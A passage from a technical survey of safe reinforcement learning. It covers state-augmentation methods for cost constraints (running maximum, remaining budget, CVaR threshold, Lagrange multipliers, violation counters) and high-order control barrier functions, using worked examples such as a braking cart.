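| The long-run average cost per step | Violation counter $v$ | $v\leftarrow v+c-b$ |

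### The running maximum

In principle, a state-wise limit that must hold with certainty needs no extra variable either, because earlier costs do not affect which actions are allowed now. One learning algorithm adds the running maximum to the state because of how it handles the limit.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from a weaker limit, on the expected cost of each step. An episode of $H$ steps then has $H$ constraints, and the computation grows nearly with the cube of $H$. They replace all of these with one limit on the expected value of the largest cost in the episode. Standard algorithms work with sums, so the researchers turn the maximum into a sum of increments:

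$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t$$

With costs of 1, 0, 3 and 2, the increments are 1, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 3. The next $M$ depends only on the current $M$ and the current cost, so the pair $(s,M)$ has the Markov property. The increments add up to the maximum only if they are not discounted, so the theory covers episodes of finite length.

The new limit, on the expected maximum cost, is stricter than the limits on each step's expected cost that it replaces. If each of ten steps has an independent 10 per cent chance of a cost of 1, the expected cost of each step is 0.1, but the expected maximum is 0.65. The limit still applies to an average over runs, so single runs can exceed it. Once the agent has incurred a cost of 3 in a run, further costs of up to 3 leave the maximum unchanged, so the constraint does not discourage them.

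Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments. A nonnegative quantity that averages zero must be zero in almost every run, so a policy that met this limit would be safe at every step. But $M$ stays at zero until the first violation, so observing it can't help the agent avoid that violation.

The variable also makes learning harder. The cost critic has to predict how much further $M$ will rise, and the correct prediction is zero at every step after the worst one, so most of the training targets are zero. Zhao and colleagues discard zero targets until they no longer outnumber the others. On a drone task with eight hazards, this raised the reward and brought costs close to zero. Repeating the non-zero targets instead gave no promising results.

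In tasks with simulated robots, including a drone, a four-legged walker and an arm, the method came close to zero cost, while CPO, Lagrangian methods and two methods that correct unsafe actions did not. On a humanoid task, it had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several baselines, because it took longer detours around hazards. The researchers did not test a version that hides $M$ from the policy, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from observing $M$ and how much from the new objective. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the running maximum but aims to meet the limit with high probability, not just on average.

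### Cumulative cost, and why exact budgets are hard

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) requires the cumulative cost $C$ to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the almost-sure constraint from the previous section, and $C$ is the budget minus what remains of it. The two constraints differ when costs can be negative, as when an electric car recharges. The anytime constraint rules out running flat partway through a trip, even if the car would have ended the trip with a full battery.

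The pair $(s,C)$ is sufficient for the same reason as $(s,z)$. The problem is that $C$ can take a very large number of values. Suppose a robot passes 30 shortcuts and can take or skip each one, and their costs are 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time. Every combination of shortcuts has a different total cost, so $C$ has more than a billion possible values.

No algorithm is likely to avoid this in general, because McMahan and Zhu prove that computing a policy with any non-trivial guarantee of near-optimal reward is NP-hard. With an expected constraint, by contrast, a linear program can solve the problem in polynomial time, because the constraint is linear in the discounted frequencies of states and actions.

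McMahan and Zhu avoid the hardness by relaxing the budget from $d$ to $d+\varepsilon$ or $d(1+\varepsilon)$ and tracking a rounded version of the cost. In a simple version with a budget of 10, an episode of 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.01. Rounding removes less than 0.01 per step, so less than 1 in total. A run with a rounded total of at most 10 therefore has a true cost below 11, and the planner needs only 1,001 values of $C$.

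Because the method rounds costs down, it never overestimates a policy's cost, so the planner never rejects a policy that meets the original budget. The policy it finds therefore collects at least as much reward as the best policy under that budget. The method runs in polynomial time as long as individual costs are not too large compared with the budget or the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu argue that, given the hardness result, no better guarantee is possible in the worst case.

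A neural network can take $C$ as a numeric input, so it doesn't need a table of the values of $C$. This saves memory, but the hardness result still applies, and training is not guaranteed to find a good policy.

### A threshold for the worst runs

A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) allows some high-cost runs but limits their average cost. At a level of 90 per cent, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs. If 90 out of 100 runs have a cost of 2, five have a cost of 6 and five have a cost of 10, the average cost of all 100 runs is 2.6 and the CVaR is 8.

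A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the same number without sorting the runs. For a total cost $D$ and a level $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D-\nu,0)\big]\Big)$$

In the example, $\nu=0$ gives 26 and $\nu=10$ gives 10, while any $\nu$ from 2 to 6 gives the minimum of 8.

Once $\nu$ is fixed, the only part that depends on the agent's behaviour is the expected excess over $\nu$. The agent therefore needs to know how much of $\nu$ it has left. This amount, $x$, starts at $\nu$ and decreases by each cost, or follows the update for $z$ if costs are discounted. At the end of the run, the excess is $-x$ if $x$ is negative and zero otherwise. Given $s$ and $x$, earlier costs have no further effect on the outcome.

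The variable $x$ looks like the remaining budget, but a negative value means that every further unit of cost adds a full unit to the excess, not that the agent has failed. Another difference is that a designer knows $d$ in advance but not the threshold $\nu$. The best threshold depends on how costs vary under the policy, which changes during training, so the algorithm has to search for the threshold and the policy together. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed methods for this in 2018. Yu, Bae and Lee report in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) that these methods converge with probability one to a locally optimal policy, under assumptions about sampling and approximation.

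### One running total, several penalties

The same state variable can be used to enforce several kinds of constraint if the penalty changes. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the cumulative cost to the state and penalises only the runs that go over budget, whereas a Lagrangian method penalises every unit of cost in every run.

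In their main version, the agent loses $\lambda D$ if a run's total cost $D$ exceeds $d$. The step that breaks the budget incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times all the cost accumulated so far, including its own, and each later step incurs $\lambda$ times its own cost. With a budget of 4, a step with a cost of 2 incurs no penalty if the agent has accumulated no cost, $5\lambda$ if it has accumulated 3, and $2\lambda$ if it has accumulated 5. An agent that could not observe $C$ would receive three different rewards for the same step for no apparent reason.

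| Penalty on a run over budget | What the optimal policy achieves |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ times the total cost | Average cost at most $d$, if $\lambda$ is large enough |
| $\lambda$ times the excess over $d$ | Best reward for some limit on the average excess |
| $\lambda$ times a fixed amount | Best reward for some limit on the probability of going over |

In the last two rows, the limit shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows. A designer who wants a particular limit has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial. Jiang and colleagues call the limit on excess a CVaR constraint, but they fix the threshold $\nu$ at the budget instead of searching for it.

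For the first row, Jiang and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ is large enough when

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\Psi^*-\overline\Psi}{\phi^*}$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best reward with no constraint, and $\overline\Psi$ is the best reward if no run may exceed the budget $d$. The quantity $\phi^*$ is $d$ minus the highest average cost any policy can reach when runs that exceed the budget are counted as zero. If some policy has a cost of exactly $d$ in every run, $\phi^*$ is zero and the theorem gives no finite $\lambda$.

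A small example with a budget of 4 compares the new penalty with the Lagrangian one. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must take each route with probability at least 0.1. With the Lagrangian penalty, the agent prefers the third route once $8-5\lambda<3-3\lambda$, which requires $\lambda>2.5$. With the new penalty, the condition is $8-5\lambda<3$, so any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough.

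Both methods end up with the same policy, which takes the third route 80 per cent of the time and earns 4 at an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8, which does not follow from its own figures). The smaller $\lambda$ therefore doesn't produce a better policy, though Jiang and colleagues argue that it helps the agent become safe sooner in training. They also call the infinite penalty of Sauté RL too conservative here, because Sauté RL earns only 3. But they dropped the minimum probability of 0.1 for that method alone. Without the minimum, their own method would also take the third route every time and earn 3.

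Splitting runs evenly between the high-cost routes and the third one would give an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of exactly 4. Neither method finds this policy, because each maximises a fixed combination of reward and penalty. That combination favours one kind of route or the other, except at a single value of $\lambda$ where both kinds score equally.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the variable and the penalty each contribute. They compared three versions of SAC: the original; one that observes $C$ and tries to choose only actions whose predicted total cost fits the budget; and Safe SAC, which adds the reward penalty to the second version. One task was an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits and a budget of 2, enough for about one pit. In an earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023),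 Jiang, Mai and colleagues report that only Safe SAC performed well on the grid while meeting the constraint. In a highway driving task, the second version, without the penalty, was safe but overcautious.

The comparison did not include a version with the penalty but without $C$, so it shows the value of the penalty more clearly than that of the variable. Sootla and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their double pendulum, and the agent became overcautious when they hid $z$ but kept the penalty. The two studies suggest that the variable and the penalty work best together, although neither study tested all the combinations on a single task.

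### The Lagrange multiplier as a state variable

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) starts from the failure to find a mixed policy. In its example, a robot must monitor two sites from a base. From the base, the robot must go to one of the sites. At a site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base.

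Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, because it gives each place a third of the time. Now try to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward of 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ at site 1 and $\lambda_2$ at site 2:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base every other step. That leaves half its time for the sites, which need two thirds.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the robot does best by staying at one site forever.
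- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the site with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same, and the reward gives no guidance.

A weighted reward with fixed weights cannot single out the optimal policy. The plain state is still sufficient, as the classical result says, because tossing the coin requires no memory.

Memory can replace the coin. A robot that repeats the sequence base, site 1, site 1, base, site 2, site 2 also spends a third of its time in each place. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide this memory by adding the multipliers to the state. If $r_i$ is 1 when the robot is at site $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the required share of time, the update after each step is

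$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i-\eta\,(r_i-c_i)\big)$$

(One can also update the multipliers less often, using the average of $r_i$ over several steps.) With $\eta=0.3$ and a required share of one third, $\lambda_1$ rises by 0.1 for every step away from site 1 and falls by 0.2 for every step there. This multiplier therefore measures how far the robot has fallen behind. When $\lambda_1$ passes 1 and is the larger of the two multipliers, the robot goes to site 1 and stays until $\lambda_1$ has fallen again.

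Training produces one policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as input and maximises the weighted reward for any multipliers it might be given. In use, the agent keeps updating the multipliers. The next multiplier depends only on the current one and on what has just happened, so the enlarged state is Markov.

The main theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the averages used in the updates are unbiased. The long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, and the reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the gap between any $r_i$ and $c_i$. But the updates can never stop, because an agent that freezes its multipliers goes back to one of the failing policies above.

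In a simulation of the monitoring task, the policy at site 1 switched between always leaving and always staying, and the robot's share of time there averaged one third. A standard primal-dual method, which trains the policy while the multiplier changes, switched much more slowly because it had to relearn the policy each time. Its multiplier passed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not change until about episode 390,000. In a larger test with four regions that needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

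Sootla and colleagues object that a multiplier is a poor indicator of risk within an episode. If it changes only between episodes, an agent that has used 1 of its budget of 40 sees the same multiplier as one that has used 39. The objection is weaker when the multiplier changes at every step, as it did in the four-region test. Even then, the multiplier can't fall below zero, so any surplus is lost, and the agent can't tell from $\lambda$ whether another cost of 2 would exceed the budget. The multiplier suits a constraint on the long-run average, where later steps can always make up for earlier ones, but not a budget that every run must stay within.

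A single multiplier also weights cost equally in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this tends to make policies overcautious in safe areas and leave them unsafe in dangerous ones. For state-wise limits, they train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. The network takes the existing state as input and adds nothing to it, but it is unstable to train, partly because high penalties spread to safe states near a hazard. They stabilize it by adding a quadratic penalty and training the network towards a calculated target.

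### A violation counter with a bounded penalty

Changing multipliers also make it harder to bound how much an agent loses while it learns, because every change in $\lambda$ changes the reward and therefore all the value estimates. Yu and colleagues avoid this by moving the record of past violations into the state, so the reward function stays fixed.

Yu and colleagues study an agent that runs for $T$ steps without resets in a world with finitely many states. Each step has a known constraint value $g$ between $-1$ and $1$, whose long-run average must be at least zero. If each step has a cost $c$ and the average cost may not exceed $b$, then $g=b-c$. They measure regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the constraint, and violation, which is $-\sum_t g_t$.

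The added variable is a counter that starts at zero and follows $v_{t+1}=v_t-g_t$. (They call it $z$, but it rises with violations, whereas the remaining budget falls.) The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(v_t)-\Phi(v_{t+1})$$

where $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, a curve that is flat at first, then quadratic, then a straight line:

$$\Phi(v)=\begin{cases}0 & v\le 0\\ \Lambda v^2/(2W) & 0<v\le W\\ \Lambda\,(v-W/2) & v>W\end{cases}$$

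With $\Lambda=4$ and $W=10$, the same unit of violation has very different effects:

| Counter moves from | To | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 6 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.8 |
| 20 | 21 | −4 |

The agent gets each penalty back if the counter later returns to where it was. Over the whole run, the potentials in the middle cancel in pairs, and since $\Phi(v_1)=0$, only the last one remains:

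$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t-\Phi(v_{T+1})$$

Yu and colleagues show that their algorithm's regret on the reshaped problem is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The telescoping sum then implies that the original regret plus $\Phi(v_{T+1})$ is also of order $\sqrt T$. Because $\Phi$ is never negative, the original regret is at most of this order.

Bounding the violation takes one more step, because an agent could in principle offset a large $\Phi$ with extra reward from breaking the constraint. Suppose some policy satisfies the constraint with an average margin of $\sigma$. Duality then implies that each unit of violation can add at most about $1/\sigma$ to the reward. Yu and colleagues set $\Lambda=2/\sigma$, so beyond $W$ the penalty for each unit of violation is twice the most reward it could add. With $W=\sqrt T$, the final counter must also be of order $\sqrt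 T$.

The algorithm divides the run into $\sqrt T$ stretches of $\sqrt T$ steps. Before each stretch, it plans backwards over all combinations of state and counter, giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It also caps how much the estimated value can differ between states with the same counter. The counter carries over between stretches. Because its update is known, the agent can pool experience from every value of $v$. The extra variable therefore adds computation but no unknown dynamics.

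The order of $\sqrt T$ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good, and that some policy based on the current state is optimal. Under these conditions, earlier algorithms that ran in reasonable time guaranteed only $T^{2/3}$. At a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, before constants. The constants can be large, since they include the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The algorithm also needs to know $\sigma$ and how widely certain long-run values vary between states.

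In simulations of 32,000 steps on a small chain of states, regret and constraint violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. With two of the earlier algorithms, violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Sauté RL's infinite penalty suits a limit that no run may break, but it makes values unbounded, so a regret analysis of this kind would fail. It also gives an agent that is over budget no reason to prefer a small overrun to a large one. The Huber penalty never exceeds $\Lambda$ per step and rewards the agent for recovering, but it allows violations. Even if the average violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the violation at any particular step can be serious. And because the potential is flat below zero, an agent that has built up a surplus of 50 can use all of it on violations without penalty.

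### Several constraints and coarse grids

With several constraints, each of these methods needs one added variable per constraint. A robot with limits on energy, noise and vibration has to track three totals. A neural network can take these as three more inputs, but a table needs a separate entry for every combination of totals. With 1,001 levels for each total, every original state becomes about a billion states. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Chen and colleagues that tracks several remaining budgets on a grid and learns efficiently from data, but whose computation grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

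A fine grid takes a lot of computation even with one constraint. For a run of $T$ steps, the grid in Yu and colleagues' theorem has a spacing of $1/\sqrt T$ and up to $4T^{3/2}+1$ values. For 32,000 steps, that is up to about 23 million values for each original state. The running time grows as $T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long needs about 316 times the computation.

A coarser grid would save time, but rounding errors add up. Suppose the counter moves in whole units and each step adds a violation of 0.4. Rounding to the nearest unit returns the counter to zero every time, so after 100 steps it is still zero when the true total is 40. With a spacing of $1/\sqrt T$, the accumulated error is at most of order $\sqrt T$, which is no worse than the theorem's bound. Halving the spacing halves the largest error but doubles the number of levels, and with three constraints it multiplies the number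 of combinations by eight.

Neural networks don't need a grid of states, but training still has to cover the larger state space. Jiang and colleagues found that Safe DQN, their version of an algorithm that estimates a value for each of a few possible actions, could not learn to merge into motorway traffic with even one total added to the state. They attributed the failure to the size of the extended state space. Safe SAC learned the same task with the same added variable.

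## Whether the agent needs the constraint's rate of change

The variables in the last two sections mostly record costs the agent has already incurred. The agent needs no such record to follow a rule such as "never hit the wall", but it may need to know how fast the margin is shrinking, as the example of the three cars on the test track showed.

Suppose a cart is 10 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A cart with speed $v$ and braking $a$ stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres. At 8 m/s it needs 6.4 metres, so it can stop with 3.6 metres to spare. At 12 m/s, with the same 10-metre margin, it needs 14.4 metres and will hit the wall at 6.6 m/s even under full braking.

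An agent that sees only the margin can still be safe if it knows the cart's top speed. If the top speed is 12 m/s, the agent can brake fully whenever the cart is within 14.4 metres of the wall. But a cart that reaches that distance at 8 m/s then stops 8 metres short of the wall, and the agent can't move it closer because its rule there is always to brake. An agent that also sees the speed can brake later when the cart is slower, so it can use those 8 metres.

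### What the agent controls

Whether the agent needs to observe its speed depends on how it is controlled. A slow warehouse robot, for example, reaches any commanded speed almost at once. An agent that sets its speed directly in this way can stop wherever it is, so it only needs to observe the margin.

If the agent sets the acceleration, it needs the margin and the speed. If it can only set how quickly the acceleration changes, perhaps because the brakes take time to build up pressure, it needs to know the present acceleration too. Say it can change the acceleration by at most 10 m/s² every second, up to 5 m/s² in either direction. Here are three carts, all 10 metres from the wall and moving at 8 m/s:

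| Present acceleration | Time to reach full braking | Distance needed to stop | Is 10 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s² | none | 6.4 m | yes |
| Coasting | 0.5 s | 8.3 m | yes |
| Speeding up at 5 m/s² | 1 s | 15.2 m | no |

The relative degree of a constraint measures this. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines it as the number of times the constrained quantity must be differentiated with respect to time before the control input appears. In the paper's example, a car must keep a minimum gap to the car in front. This constraint has relative degree two, as did the constraint on the car heading for the barrier. For the cart, the relative degree is one, two or three, depending on the controls.

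Let $h$ be the margin, so that $h\ge 0$ is safe (the opposite sign from Li and colleagues' notation earlier). For a constraint of relative degree $r$, the margin after a time $t$ is

$$h(t)=h+\dot h\,t+\frac{\ddot h\,t^2}{2}+\dots+\frac{h^{(r-1)}\,t^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}+\text{the effect of the controls}$$

where dots and raised indices mark derivatives at the present moment. The agent can influence only the last term. If two situations differ in any of the earlier terms, the same actions can be safe in one and fatal in the other. That is why a constraint of relative degree $r$ generally calls for derivatives up to order $r-1$.

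Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, call these lower derivatives generalized inertia. They assume that the agent can always push the $r$th derivative in the safe direction with some minimum strength $a_{max}$. The future margin under that push is then a polynomial in time, and its lowest point shows whether the agent can still avoid a violation. For relative degree two and a shrinking margin, the lowest point is

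$$h-\frac{\dot h^2}{2a_{max}}$$

This is the margin minus the braking distance, which is 3.6 metres for the cart at 8 m/s and −4.4 metres at 12 m/s. For higher relative degrees, a computer must find the lowest point by solving for the polynomial's roots, but Breeden and Panagou note that the relative degree is usually four or less.

An agent that knows the margin and the speed may still be unable to tell whether it is safe, because the strength of the push can depend on something it doesn't observe, such as the road surface. On ice, the cart's brakes might manage only 2 m/s², and then even 8 m/s is too fast.

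In this report, "higher-order" constraint information always means derivatives in time. Papers on reinforcement learning also use the phrase for two other things. One is the first and second derivatives of the expected cost with respect to the policy's parameters, which a training algorithm may compute to adjust a neural network. The other is the variance of the total cost, a second-order statistic that measures the spread between runs. Neither gives the agent the constraint's current rate of change.

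### High-order barrier conditions

A control barrier function enforces a limit on future states by restricting the current action. For a constraint of relative degree one, a common rule is $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, where $h$ is the safety margin and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink no faster than $\alpha$ times its current value. With $\alpha=1$ per second, a cart with direct speed control may approach a wall at up to 10 m/s from 10 metres away, but only 1 m/s from 1 metre away.

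For a cart that controls its acceleration, this rule is no use, because nothing the agent does now changes $\dot h$ now. Xiao and Belta's solution is to apply the rule more than once. For relative degree two, with constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they define

$$\psi_1=\dot h+\alpha_1h,\qquad \psi_2=\dot\psi_1+\alpha_2\psi_1$$

and require $\psi_2\ge 0$. (They also allow other increasing functions in place of the constants.) Writing $u$ for the cart's acceleration and substituting $\dot h=-v$ and $\ddot h=-u$ gives

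$$u\le \alpha_1\alpha_2h-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)v$$

A safety filter checks the agent's proposed acceleration against this limit and changes it as little as possible. Xiao and Belta prove that if $h$ and $\psi_1$ start nonnegative and the controls always obey the limit, both stay nonnegative.

Suppose $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=2$. At 10 metres and 8 m/s, the acceleration limit is −4 m/s², so the filter makes the cart brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the agent keeps trying to go faster, the filter holds the acceleration exactly at the limit, and the required braking rises to 4.5 m/s², which the brakes can manage, before falling. At 10 metres and 12 m/s, $\psi_1$ is −2, so the guarantee does not apply, and the cart can't in fact stop in time.

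With both constants set to 1, the filter would require a cart moving at 8 m/s to brake at 6 m/s². The brakes can't do this, even though the cart has plenty of room to stop. The theorem assumes that some available action meets the limit, so the designer has to choose constants that suit the brakes.

Breeden and Panagou avoid this by building the braking limit into the barrier itself. They simulated a spacecraft flying around a sphere and compared two such barriers with an older one. All three kept the spacecraft safe, but partway through the flight the older barrier required more thrust than the engines could produce, and the simulation continued only because the researchers let it exceed the limit. They also flew a simulated spacecraft safely around the asteroid Eros, with a separate barrier for each of 7,790 points on its surface.

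A high-order barrier keeps the system within a smaller set of states than the original constraint allows. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) explains that in mechanical systems, this means that the safe distance depends on speed. For the cart, the distance must be at least $v/\alpha_1$, so a filter without information about speed could not check whether its guarantee applies. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) builds ordinary barriers into learned controllers for systems with first-order dynamics and high-order barriers for those with second-order dynamics.

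The relative degree can also vary across states. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) gives a constraint on a cart that has relative degree two everywhere except at position $x=0$. The constraint $1-x^2\ge 0$, which keeps the cart within a metre of a centre point, behaves this way. Its second derivative is $-2v^2-2xu$, so the acceleration $u$ has no effect on it at the centre. With the constants 1 and 2, no action satisfies the barrier rule if the cart crosses the centre faster than 1 m/s, even though at 2 m/s it could stop within 40 centimetres. The designer can fix this by writing the constraint as two limits, $x\le 1$ and $x\ge -1$, each of which has relative degree two everywhere.

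### A buffer in the derivatives

These filters need equations for how the system moves, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) presents a method that needs only a simulator or robot to query. It enforces a limit $y\le y_{max}$, where $y$ is a linear combination of the state variables and the relative degree is at least two.

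The method puts a buffer in front of the limit, starting at some $y_{min}$. The buffer covers a range of speeds as well as positions. A trajectory may enter it while moving towards the limit, but the highest speed it allows falls in a straight line from $\dot y_{max}$ at the entrance to zero at the limit:

$$\dot y\le\beta\,(y_{max}-y),\qquad \beta=\frac{\dot y_{max}}{y_{max}-y_{min}}$$

For higher relative degrees, the buffer has similar bounds on the further derivatives, up to order $r-1$. Inside it, the policy must satisfy a dissipation condition on the derivative that the controls affect:

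$$y^{(r)}\le-\beta\,y^{(r-1)}$$

For relative degree two, this means the system must brake harder the faster it approaches the limit. The remaining distance then shrinks no faster than $e^{-\beta t}$, so it never reaches zero.

Checking this at every point of the buffer would take far too much computation. Bouvier and colleagues therefore use a neural network whose output is an affine function of the state inside the buffer (a weighted sum plus a constant). It is then enough to check the corners, with a slightly stricter condition:

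$$y^{(r)}\le-2\varepsilon-\beta\,y^{(r-1)}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the system's own response departs from an affine function inside the buffer.

They tested the method on a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the pole must not lean more than 0.2 radians to one side. The buffer ran from 0.1 to 0.2 radians and allowed speeds of up to 1 radian per second at the entrance, so $\beta=10$. They estimated $\varepsilon=0.53$ from sampled states. With these values, the policy had to produce an angular acceleration of −11.06 radians per second squared or lower at a corner where the pole enters at full speed, one of only 12 corners to check in the buffer.

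Bouvier and colleagues trained this affine policy and an ordinary neural network with PPO, and encouraged both to meet the condition at the corners. None of the affine policy's trajectories that entered the buffer crossed the limit, but some of the ordinary policy's did.

The guarantee holds only if the system is deterministic, the cart stays within the range of positions and speeds that the buffer covers, and $\varepsilon$ is not an underestimate. Samples alone can't ensure the last condition. The guarantee doesn't cover a pole that reaches 0.1 radians at more than 1 radian per second, but such a pole may be impossible to recover anyway.

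The most important assumption here is that one can convert the agent's state into a list that starts with $y$ and its derivatives, $\dot y,\dots,y^{(r-1)}$, and back again, without knowing the system's equations. Bouvier and colleagues call this mild, which is true in the pole task because the state already includes the angular speed and the conversion only reorders the variables. The assumption would fail if the agent had only an angle sensor.

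Their other test was landing a simulated space shuttle. The state consists of altitude, speed and flight-path angle, and the agent can work out the vertical speed from the last two with basic trigonometry. The shuttle started at 500 feet, and a soft landing required a vertical speed of at most 6 feet per second near the ground. The buffer covered the last 50 feet, and every trajectory of the affine policy that entered it reached the conditions for a soft landing. The ordinary policy hit the ground too fast and crashed.

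Both policies had the same information about vertical speed, so the crashes show that having the derivative is not enough to prevent them. Neither test included an agent without the derivative, so the tests don't measure how much it helps.

### When the derivatives add nothing

If the agent already observes the full physical state, adding the constraint's lower derivatives gives it no new information. In the pole task, it would receive the angular speed twice. In the shuttle task, the agent could already compute the vertical speed from its other observations, though adding it as an input might make learning easier because the network would not have to learn the formula.

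The derivatives may also be unnecessary if the agent has a safety value function, which combines everything relevant into one number. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, define one with a very simple reward. The agent gets 1 for every step that ends in a safe state, and the episode ends with a 0 at the first violation. If the agent can stay safe forever, the best possible discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If a violation is unavoidable within $k$ steps, the best possible total is

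$$V^*=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the cart at 8 m/s has a value of 100. The cart at 12 m/s will hit the wall in 22 steps of 0.05 seconds, so its value is about 20. Unlike the margin, the value distinguishes the two carts, as would a learned estimate of the time left before a violation.

Tan and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable threshold from $V^*$ gives a control barrier function if the system is deterministic and the violation always follows the point of no return within some maximum number of steps. The result holds even when a learned value has large errors. If the maximum is 10 steps, their formula allows errors of up to about 45 on this scale of 0 to 100 (the paper gives 47).

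With a safety value function, the policy doesn't have to interpret the speed itself, but the system still has to measure or estimate it. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, also with a pole on a cart, the value network received the positions and speeds of both. If it had received only the positions at one moment, it would have had to give the same value to a slow pole and a fast one in the same position.

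The experiment also showed that a high task score is poor evidence that a network has learned which states are safe. A standard network earned an average of 493 out of a possible 500, yet its value function met the conditions for a barrier at only 48 per cent of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75 per cent, and adding training on known unsafe states brought it close to 100. Tan and colleagues then used the value functions to override dangerous actions by an agent acting at random, but even the best version failed to prevent some violations.

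### One number per constraint

When the sensors do not measure the speed, the obvious approach is to estimate the full state and pass the estimate to the filter. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, show that this is often more than the filter needs. They study linear systems with states $x$, controls $u$ and sensor readings $y$:

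$$\dot x=Ax+Bu,\qquad y=Cx$$

For a constraint $h(x)=f^\top x+d\ge 0$ of relative degree $r$, the high-order barrier condition becomes

$$z+f^\top A^{r-1}B\,u+d\,\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_r\ge 0,\qquad z=f^\top(A+\alpha_1I)\cdots(A+\alpha_rI)\,x$$

The state appears only through $z$, a single number, so the filter needs one such number per constraint, however many variables the system has.

For the cart at position $p$ with the wall at $L$ and constants 1 and 2, $z=-2p-3v$ and the rule is $u\le 2L+z$. A cart 10 metres from the wall at 8 m/s must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and so must a cart 4 metres away at 4 m/s. Both have the same $z$, so the filter can apply the rule without distinguishing between them.

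Mousavi and colleagues then ask whether the sensors reveal $z$. They call $z$ functionally observable if any two starting states that produce the same readings under the same controls also produce the same $z$ throughout. It is functionally detectable if the two values of $z$ may differ at first but their difference always goes to zero over time.

Suppose the cart has a position sensor but no speed sensor. Two carts with the same position at every moment also have the same speed, so they have the same $z$. Position readings over time are therefore enough to determine $z$, although a single reading is not.

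Now suppose the cart has only a speed sensor. Two carts can match in speed forever while one stays 5 metres closer to the wall. Their values of $z$ then always differ by $5\alpha_1\alpha_2$, or 10 with the constants above, so $z$ is neither observable nor detectable. Changing the constants can't remove this difference, because both must be positive. The cart could track its position by adding up its movements from a known starting point, but any error in that starting point would never go away.

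The general test is how the part of the system's motion that the sensors miss affects $h$. If every such effect decays on its own, $z$ is detectable. If there are also at most $r$ such effects and each decays without oscillating, $z$ can be made observable. To see why, take relative degree two and suppose that two states with identical readings differ in $h$ by an amount that decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Their values of $z$ differ by $(\alpha_1-\lambda)(\alpha_2-\lambda)$ times that amount, so setting $\alpha_1=\lambda$ removes the difference.

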